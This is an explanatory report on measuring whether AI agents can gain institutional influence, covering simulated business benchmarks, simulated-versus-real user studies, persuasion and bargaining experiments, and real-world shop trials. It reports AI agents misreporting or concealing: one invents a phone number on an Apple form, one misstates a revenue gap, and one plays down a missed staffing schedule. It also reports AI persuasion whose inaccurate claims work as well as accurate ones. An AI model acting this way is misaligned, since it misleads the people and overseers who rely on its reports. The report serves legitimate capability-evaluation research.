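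Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in three starting worlds. In a solo version, each model faced clubs run by fixed scripts, while in an arena version, all 15 models and one scripted manager competed in the same league. Claude Fable 5 finished first in both, but ten models won the league title at least once, and the middle of the solo rankings changed when the models faced rivals that adapted. The rankings also settled only late in the 20 years. These results support the worry that a short test against passive counterparties will often pick the wrong winner, at least among models of similar strength.

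The models learned poorly from refusals. They needed a median of 30 offers per completed signing, and they failed to learn the hidden prices even after hundreds of rejected bids. This could matter a good deal for influence, since a firm that cannot work out why banks keep refusing it will have trouble getting a loan. But a rejected bid in FM-Bench makes the next one harder by a fixed rule, whereas a loan officer may explain what was wrong with the application.

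FM-Bench still ends after year 20. Models with higher scores cut their slow-paying investments as the last season approached, which makes sense only because no seasons follow. Wang and colleagues reduce the incentive to strip the club by counting net worth and squad value over the last three seasons.

Their scoring also plays down runaway success. The part of the score for trophies is

18 × ln(1 + H ÷ 60)

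where H is the number of honours points and a league title is worth 100. The first title therefore adds about 17.7 to the score and the second only 8.7. This stops one lucky dynasty from dominating the results, and it is a reasonable choice for ranking managers. Someone worried about concentrated power would want the opposite, because a club that wins every title for 20 years is exactly the case they are looking for.

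Comparisons between models and people give mixed results. Six first-time players tried the solo version. Four of their clubs failed, and the best player finished at the bottom of the models' table. But in Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy would earn about four times as much as the best model. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the results of six beginners are weak evidence of how an experienced player would do. It would be rash to conclude that models are generally better or worse than people at running simulated businesses.

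CoffeeBench, by Sugiura and colleagues, uses a simpler setup in which one model at a time faces the same fixed reference agents. Wang and colleagues class it among the simulations that do not push back. Fixed opponents make results easier to compare, because models tested in March and October face the same competition, while an Arena result depends on the other participants. However, fixed opponents are less suitable for studying social feedback.

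In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to get a payment from another. There is no business to run, so the result, unlike the vending machine's balance, doesn't depend on stock control. But the model being asked for money has no bills, and it loses nothing real by giving simulated money away. MakeMePay can show that one model is better than another at getting money out of a language model. Whether the better model would also be better at getting money out of a person depends on how closely the paying model resembles a person.

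### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users directly with real people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop, normally with a language model playing the customer. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent throughout. The people followed written instructions and then filled in a survey about how the agent had done.

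To compare the simulated users with people, Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six components, four of which cover how customers behave. For each habit, such as writing short messages, the researchers take the rate among people (H) and the rate for the simulator (M) and calculate

score = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of H and M) ÷ (H + M)

A habit scores 100 if people and the model show it equally often. If 29.0% of people's messages are short and only 1.0% of GPT-4o's are, that habit scores 6.7. The other two components compare how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it afterwards.

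Three separate groups of people did all the tasks, so Zhou and colleagues could also compare the groups with each other. That comparison gave a score of 92.7, the realistic ceiling for a simulator. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Politeness, length and manner of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
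| Information pattern | How much detail the customer gives at a time | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, blame and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for more than 40% of the total gap of nearly 17 points. For many purposes that would be a minor fault, since a simulated wholesaler can be too polite and still grant credit to the right customers. The outcome component matters more for a test of influence, and the best simulator is only about four points behind on it. The total gap therefore probably understates how well this simulator predicts success. The gap in ratings is more worrying, because an organisation's opinion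 of a partner affects whether it deals with that partner again.

The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave order numbers and other details at the start, whereas a real customer might write only that she needs help with a return. They were polite much more often (in 49.0% of messages for GPT-4o, against 15.3% for people). When a conversation went badly, people tended to complain that it was ridiculous, while the simulators often suggested another approach. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

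Better models are not reliably better stand-ins for people. Four models that developers had specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. The agent succeeded less often with these simulators than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to realistic stubbornness. When they rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they tried, and the error in predicted success grew.

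When used as a judge, GPT-5.1 also rated the agent much more human-like than the people who had dealt with it did, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. τ-bench's usual scoring program, which checks whether the final database matches the expected one, was not a good substitute for people's judgement either. People considered 70.6% of the runs it marked as failures to be successes, and a third of the runs it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

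An earlier study was more favourable to simulation. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, asked 40 people to shop with Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, and then built a "digital twin" of each, a language model given that person's background and preferences. The twins matched their originals well on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of the twins' purchases that were correct with the share of real purchases they reproduced.) But a twin and its original chose the same product only about 2% of the time. The F1 score is also less impressive if most people bought something. If 82% did, twins that always bought would also score 0.9.

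If simulated lenders were equally uneven, they might predict roughly how many applicants get a loan but not which ones. An assessor who wants to know whether a particular AI system could win a bank loan over its competitors needs to predict which applicants succeed.

### Too high on some tasks, too low on others

The figures from Zhou and colleagues suggest that simulation mostly overstates success. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that it overstates success on some tasks and understates it on others. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. To get tasks of varying difficulty, they first ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as the customer too, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five.

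On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, where it never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that testing with simulated users overestimates success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimates it on the most difficult ones.

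These errors partly cancel out in the overall average. Across the six difficulty levels, the simulated success rate averages 50% by design, and the success rate with Americans averaged 45.2%, a difference of only 4.8 percentage points. At individual levels, however, simulated and real success differed by about 15 percentage points on average. An assessor who checked only the overall average would think the simulation was fairly accurate.

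Part of the understatement on hard tasks may come from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. A simulated success rate of zero can't be too high, so any error in it must be an underestimate. An agent that completes a task 15% of the time in simulation would also have a 44% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task among the "impossible" ones. Even so, a true simulated rate of 15% would be only half the rate the agent achieved with people.

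Chance selection is less likely to explain the overstatement at 60%. The agent succeeded in about 68% of all retail tasks in simulation, so tasks that scored 60% in five runs would, if anything, tend to score slightly higher in further runs. But with only three tasks at each level, both errors are rough estimates.

The result also depends on who the people are and which model imitates them. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate on the retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. An AI system that had to win over a whole city would meet a much wider variety of people than one simulated customer can represent.

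If simulation overstates a model's success, the developer may take unnecessary precautions, but if it understates success on the hardest tasks, the developer may release the model after wrongly concluding that it can't do something with real people. A score of zero with simulated counterparties is weak evidence that a model can't gain influence, because real people sometimes supply a missing detail, accept a different solution or try again the next day.

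Neither study shows whether simulations overstate or understate an AI system's ability to gain influence. Both concern customer service, where the customer wants the agent to succeed. A bank considering a loan may be better off refusing, and a possible ally may want something in return. If simulated lenders were as accommodating as simulated customers, an AI system's first requests would succeed too often. Vending-Bench 2 tries to correct for this by making some suppliers hostile, but these could be less accommodating than real ones. Over longer periods, dishonest methods look too profitable because the simulation lacks punishments, and honest methods look too slow because it lacks loyalty and recommendations. The overall error could go in either direction, and it could differ between an honest model and a dishonest one.

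Zhou and colleagues similarly say that their findings may not extend to open-ended social interactions, and that each new setting needs its own comparison with people. All their participants came from one mostly English-speaking American population and were acting out someone else's problem. A person who had really lost the money for a flight might be considerably less patient.

Zhou and colleagues still want to keep simulated users because simulation is fast and repeatable, and it allows broad comparisons that would be too expensive with people. Sun and colleagues add that studies with people take weeks to plan and run, while developers may change their products every week or even every day. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. They also recommend reporting whether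 the agents rank in the same order in both tests. Agreement among several simulators is some reassurance that a result doesn't depend on one model, but they think it can't replace the check with people.

That check is fairly easy to arrange for customer service, because almost anyone can play a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes. A test of influence would need people who know how to judge a borrower or a business partner and who care about the outcome.

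## Controlled experiments with real people

In this kind of controlled experiment, an AI agent talks to real people. Suppose it asks 100 shopkeepers for a favour and 30 agree. That isn't enough to show that the agent is persuasive, because the same 30 might have agreed with anyone. But if the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the AI agent or a human asks each shopkeeper, the two groups will be alike on average in generosity, mood and everything else. Any difference in their answers beyond chance then comes from who asked.

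Random assignment works only if the experimenter keeps the rest of the encounter the same for both groups, including the request and the time allowed, so these experiments usually measure one skill at a time. Researchers have tested persuasion, fundraising and bargaining this way, and a few have tested cooperation over several meetings.

### Changing minds and raising money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a political policy from 0 to 100, then chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to raise that rating. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their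 partner was an AI or a human.

The human persuaders were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

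| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control chat | Further shift caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row uses only the AI conversations from the coached debaters' own experiment.)

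The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across all conditions, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

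These results probably apply better to a text-message campaign than to an application for bank credit. A bank that accepts a two-page application and takes a week to reply gives a fast writer little advantage, and its staff check the claims.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour because earlier work had found that an AI's effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers or the control AI, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control chat, canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) is very unlikely to be due to chance.

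### How long do the effects last?

Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back in September 2026. From the three opinion experiments, 2,782 participants rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. The earlier persuasion by Claude or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they gave this time.

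Shorter follow-ups can make persuasion look more durable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study with Hackenburg as lead author, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month. The full study had over 76,000 participants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?*. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001). In the later study, 1.9 points survived, about 15% of the original effect, which suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

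Two weeks may be too short to see an effect fade. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a conversation with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was as large after 14 days as at first. Changes in intellectual humility may last longer than changes in policy views, but an assessor who stopped at two weeks couldn't tell whether the effect would fade later.

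Studies with long follow-ups also lose participants. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) tested whether talking to an AI avatar, such as a beluga whale, leads people to choose greener products. Only 287 of its 576 participants returned after about two months. If people who liked the avatar were more likely to return, the later results would overstate its effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments, a little over two-thirds of participants returned, and the rate was similar for people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human.

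An AI system trying to keep a supporter would not normally go ten months without contacting that person. In *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of over 30,000 conversational turns, participants discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, which is closer to ordinary contact. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or make them grow.

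### Bargaining over money and goods

People who make a concession in bargaining lose something by it, unlike participants who change their minds about a policy. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka bargained with another person or with GPT-5.4 over how to divide 100 points, each worth 40 yen. The first player proposes a split, which the second can accept or answer with a counteroffer. The first player can then accept the counteroffer or make one final offer. Each delay reduces the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second's by 60%. If the final offer is rejected, both get nothing.

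Two players who cared only about money would immediately agree to give the second player 16 points. In the final stage, the first player could claim nearly all 100 points, worth 36 to them after two delays. To avoid that, the second player would have to offer the first 60 points in the middle stage (60 × 0.6 = 36) and keep 40, worth only 16 to the second player after one delay. The first player can therefore offer 16 at the start.

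People almost never offered so little. Their opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a human opponent and 38.2 to the AI. The AI opened with exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 cases. People accepted low offers about equally often from humans (85.3%) and from the AI (86.0%).

In a third version, the AI's earnings could determine another participant's pay, and people then accepted 97.6% of its low offers. Participants had to infer from the payment rule that another person might benefit, because Fu and colleagues did not tell them outright. Each version also had only 26 people, most of whom answered several offers, so the difference is less certain than the number of offers suggests. Still, an AI agent that bargains for a shop owner is in a similar position, since rejecting its offer also costs the owner money. The people it bargains with may treat it more kindly than they would a machine with no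 owner.

Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang, in which human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. Most outcomes resembled those of negotiations between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. A bank or wholesaler that replaced free conversation with a form might therefore remove an AI's advantage in writing quickly but still do worse against it.

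In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about which of their belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. A Claude agent with $100 to spend then advertised, haggled and closed deals for each employee without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned.

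Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, each employee was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These differences are sizeable because the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

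The employees didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus and Haiku almost identically. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Project Deal shows that people will hand over real goods when an AI has agreed to the trade for them, at least among colleagues and for small sums. It gives weaker evidence about bargaining with people, because agents bargained on both sides. Goods changed hands in only one market, which used Opus throughout, so the price differences between models come from markets whose deals nobody carried out. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also did not test people against AI. It recruited 216 people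 to bargain for money, but they bargained only with one another, as did the language models.

### Cooperation over repeated meetings

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) comes closer to measuring an alliance. Its 234 participants played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. If both cooperated, each got 30 points per round. If one betrayed the other, the betrayer got 37 and the victim nothing. If both betrayed, each got 17. Each point was worth eight pence, but only one game counted for payment.

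After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. Steady mutual cooperation would earn a player 150 points on average. Betraying a partner who never forgives would earn 37 points once and then 17 points a round for an average of four more rounds, or 105 in total. Cooperation is therefore the better choice, but only for a player who expects the partner to cooperate too.

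Participants who could not talk to their AI partner, GPT-5.2, cooperated in 49% of rounds. The rate was 84% with one chat before the game and 85% with a chat before every round. Participants cooperated about eight percentage points less with another human, even with a chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one chat was enough because the AI was predictable, nearly always opening by cooperating and rarely betraying anyone first.

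The researchers held the chat sessions with the AI in Lancaster, but held the sessions without chat and the sessions between humans in Birmingham. The estimated effect of chat and the comparison with human partners therefore both assume that students in the two places are alike. A local difference is unlikely to explain a jump of 35 percentage points, but it could explain a gap of eight.

The result contrasts with *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), in which people met each partner only once. In that study, 62% trusted an AI with money, compared with 73% who trusted a human. Conversation may remove this reluctance to trust AI, but Anwar and Georgalos can't confirm this because they had no pairs of humans who played without talking.

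When players could chat before every round, the most common strategy against humans was to copy the partner's last move, while the most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate whatever it did. The AI gave people so few reasons to retaliate that the experiment can't show how many would have stayed loyal if it had betrayed them. The AI also started each game with no memory of earlier ones, so the relationships were short.

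Participants in that experiment could not switch partners. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) gave 975 people a choice between human and AI candidates, who communicated with them first. People can learn to prefer the AI. But when the candidates' identities were hidden, people did not choose the AI more often, even though it was more trustworthy, because they credited its good behaviour to the humans. An AI system that behaves well therefore gains a reputation only if people can tell which actions were its own.

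### What would count as an ally?

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid, whereas a firm that wants to persuade a mayor has to get an appointment first. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention would be hard to get outside a paid survey. Experimenting on people who haven't agreed, as researchers did on the discussion site Reddit, can itself do harm.

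Their experiments also had no rival to answer the AI. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts directly, and five people judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of its debates and came sixth of 21 debaters. The judges generally gave it higher scores for clarity and confidence but not for how convincing it was. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much having an opponent matters, but a strong persuader may well be less effective when someone is there to reply.

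The stakes were also small. A canvasser on £140 an hour, holding six conversations in that time, raised about 40 pence more than the control chat. When the same firm raised money for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, its donors gave about £36.50 on average. A person who gives away part of an unexpected £1 bonus might well refuse to give £36.50 of their own money.

A reasonable working definition of an ally is a person or organisation that repeatedly makes sacrifices or takes risks to support an actor when it has alternatives. A changed opinion does not meet this definition because it requires no sacrifice or risk, and a single donation does not because it commits the donor to nothing further. A supplier that gives sixty days' credit takes a risk, since the buyer might never pay. If it does so again for the next three orders, the first was probably not a mistake or an experiment. The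 supplier had alternatives if other customers would have paid in cash, but one with only one possible customer may offer the same terms because it has no choice.

Some suppliers would offer these terms to any customer, so an experiment would still need a comparison group. Assessors could randomly assign suppliers to an AI or a human buyer and let a rival make a competing offer on, say, four occasions over a year. They could then count how many suppliers in each group gave credit all four times. The difference would show how many more (or fewer) allies the AI gained than a human did.

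No experiment described here meets the whole definition. The second donation decision comes fairly close, since participants could keep any money they didn't give. It showed no detectable lasting effect, but the AI had no chance to ask again, so the result is better evidence of how long the effect of one conversation lasts than of whether an AI could maintain a relationship.

Experimenters can reply that a firm must persuade people and agree terms with them before it can have allies, so measuring these skills is informative even if the experiment stops there. This is largely right, however separate skills combine into influence. If a model failed to persuade or bargain with real people despite strong elicitation, that would be good evidence that it couldn't build influence by itself, though it might still gain influence if its owner did the talking or had enough money to buy support. Success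 is less conclusive, but it rules out the reassuring assumption that present models are too unpersuasive for the question to arise.

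## Field trials with real money, customers and staff

In a field trial, an AI agent has to persuade, bargain and plan as parts of one job, and the people it deals with can lose real money by trusting it. The job might be running a shop with rent to pay, or getting a company to approve a product. This is closer to gaining institutional influence than anything in a simulation or a laboratory. But most trials happen only once, the people in charge step in when something breaks, and some customers come only because they have read about the experiment.

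### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose five dimensions for telling an open-world evaluation from an ordinary test. A typical open-world evaluation looks like this:

- The agent works with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks, and its many steps depend on one another.
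- There are only one or a few tasks, so people can study each run closely.
- People may help the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the capability in question.
- Assessors judge the agent mainly by reading its logs (the records of what it did) and not by a single score.

No single dimension decides what counts. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude played the game *Pokémon Red* counts even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people followed in detail. An agent's search for security flaws in the Firefox browser took place in a real setting, but its purpose was to fix the browser, so it would count only if somebody had systematically documented the agent's part.

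Kapoor and colleagues think that benchmarks, the large sets of automatically scored tasks that developers mostly rely on, both overstate and understate what AI can do. Developers can train a model for a task that is precise enough to score automatically, so the model can do well without having the broader ability. A capable agent can also fail for a trivial reason, such as a puzzle that a website uses to block bots. Open-world evaluations are meant to find the most an agent can do with a generous budget and some help.

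Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this method. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and two runs of one model may differ more than runs of two different models, so the method can't rank models. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers will miss things. Every piece of human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did alone. The internet also changes, so repeating a trial a year later would test the agent under different conditions.

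One success is also weak evidence about the next attempt. If an agent succeeds in its only run, an assessor can rule out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails, the assessor can rule out only rates above 95%. A single field trial can therefore show that something is possible, but hardly ever that it is impossible.

### An app for Apple's reviewers

Kapoor and colleagues first asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The task tested the agent's ability to deal with an institution more than its programming, since Apple's reviewers could reject the app. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac, a Gmail account, an account on the code-hosting site GitHub and an Apple Developer account. Setup took about eight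 hours of work and $50. They also ran two rehearsals, which stopped before submission to avoid adding to Apple's review queue.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times, and Kapoor and colleagues do not blame the agent for four of them. OpenClaw crashed once and somebody had to restart it, Apple blocks software from clicking through certain security prompts, and a person had to approve the public release. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. After a team member prompted it, it found a stored key and carried on.

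The run cost about $1,000. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Institutions are slow, so an agent that costs money each time it checks is at a disadvantage against a person who can wait for free. This agent removed most of that disadvantage without any prompting. Partway through, it delegated the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the earlier rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

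The logs also record that the agent invented a phone number when Apple's form required one, instead of asking for it. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this may have encouraged it to make up the number. They had disclosed the test because success proves a capability whether or not the agent knows it is being tested. That seems right for the app itself, but we can't tell from this trial how the agent would treat an official outside a test.

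Apple approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that did nothing and badly formatted screenshots, so approval is a poor measure of quality. It is also only limited evidence of skill with institutions, because the reviewers raised no serious objections and the agent never had to argue with someone who had said no. That is probably the hardest part of getting a licence or a loan.

The agent did nearly all of the paperwork, but people supplied the developer account, as Apple requires. Such an account carries a small amount of legal standing, which the agent had from the start.

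At $25 each, $1,000 would pay for writing and submitting 40 such apps. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, in case agents started submitting apps in bulk. A trial with one app can't show whether the fortieth would get through as easily as the first. Apple could tighten its checks after the tenth, much as the wholesalers in the earlier example stopped answering identical letters.

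### Project Vend: a fridge in the office

The first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* lasted about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

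They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose e-mails reached no one outside the experiment. The customers and their money were real, but the supplier negotiations were simulated, with people playing the role usually given to language models.

The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought many metal cubes, a craze among the staff, and priced them below cost. When an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

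Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would fix much of this, and that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree. Some of these failures matter more for influence than the losses do. For example, Claudius broke promises, which a supplier can forgive less easily than a bad price.

In December, Anthropic's follow-up on *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase in which the shop used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now browse the web, look up past dealings with customers and suppliers, see what it had paid for each item and collect money before placing an order. It still could not pay for anything without a human check.

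One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became more realistic. By December 2025, the business rarely had a losing week and had grown to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the business became profitable in spite of the chief executive.

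In one message, the chief executive reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 still to go. The correct difference is $12,350.80. The error is small, but it is a good reason to take a trial's results from bank records rather than the agent's own reports.

The customers had also changed. After months of pressing Claudius for deals, Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of it, and many had moved on to other tricks, so some of the improvement may have come from an easier environment. Employees also protected the business. When both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts, and the chief executive cancelled it. In another episode, Claudius announced that an employee had been elected the real chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reverse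 the result.

To find new adversaries, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory, and the machine went bankrupt. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the free goods included a PlayStation 5.

The newsroom test is useful because the people changed far more than the technology did. An agent that makes a profit among bored colleagues can still fail when strangers try to break it, as the reporters did. Ordinary shoppers would probably have been kinder. But anyone who gathers money and allies will eventually meet people who want to take some of it, and an agent whose shop depends on its customers' goodwill is not well prepared for them.

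Claudius found products, priced them and arranged sales, but it started with everything else a new shopkeeper struggles to get, including a site, a steady flow of customers who knew the company behind the experiment, and staff to fill the shelves. The sums were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* counted seven machines, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in sales across all its office trials, or about $2,000 per machine and less than $30 per user.

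### A shop in San Francisco

After its office trials, Andon Labs announced on 9 April 2026 that it had signed a three-year lease on a shop, Andon Market, and put an agent named Luna in charge, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a budget of $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. It chose the concept, stock and prices, and commissioned a mural. It also found and interviewed candidates, and hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs (Fortune, 2026).

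The founders told Good Morning America that in its first weeks the shop had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales, while the rent was about $7,500 a month. Over three years, the rent comes to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's budget. If half of each sale were left after paying for the goods, the shop would need $15,000 in sales every month to cover the rent, before wages. A bank would be unlikely to finance this plan, but Luna did not have to ask a bank for the money.

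A few weeks of sales are not a fair test of a shop, and SFist (2026) reported on 14 April that the founders did not expect this one to be lucrative. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) quotes the remark "We're not pushing sales." With elicitation this weak, we can infer little about Luna's capability from poor sales.

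Some of the mistakes were basic, such as Luna's failure to schedule staff for opening day. ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* reports that the lapse lasted three days and that Luna then wrote messages playing down the error.

Andon Market got more attention than most new shops do. Its home page advertises coverage by *USA Today*, NBC News, a local television station and *The New York Times*, which put the shop on its front page in April 2026. This publicity might easily be worth more than the shop's entire budget. The shop got it because an AI was in charge, not because of anything the AI did particularly well, so the second or third such shop would probably get much less.

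*On Running a Real Business*, an archived post in the agent's voice written 13 days after opening, acknowledges the problem: "The novelty brings people in once." The post also lists a book club, friendly relations with local artists and consignment deals, in which an artist leaves work at the shop and gets paid only if it sells. These deals are some of the best evidence of allies in any of the trials, because the artists take a small risk. But the agent is describing its own success, and an artist might have accepted worse terms to be in a shop that had been on the front page. A second consignment from the same artist after the reporters had left would be stronger evidence.

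The novelty may have worn off by September. On 14 September 2026, Slashdot relayed a report from the local news site SFGATE under a headline describing a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. One reporter's visit could have been on a quiet day, so sales figures for the whole summer would be much better evidence.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' next business, a café run by an AI agent named Mona using Google's Gemini, opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. In May, the Associated Press reported in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of an original budget of over $21,000. It had therefore spent at least $16,000, or closer to $22,000 if the sales income went into the same account. Much of this paid for setup, so the figures are weak evidence of whether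 the café could eventually cover its running costs.

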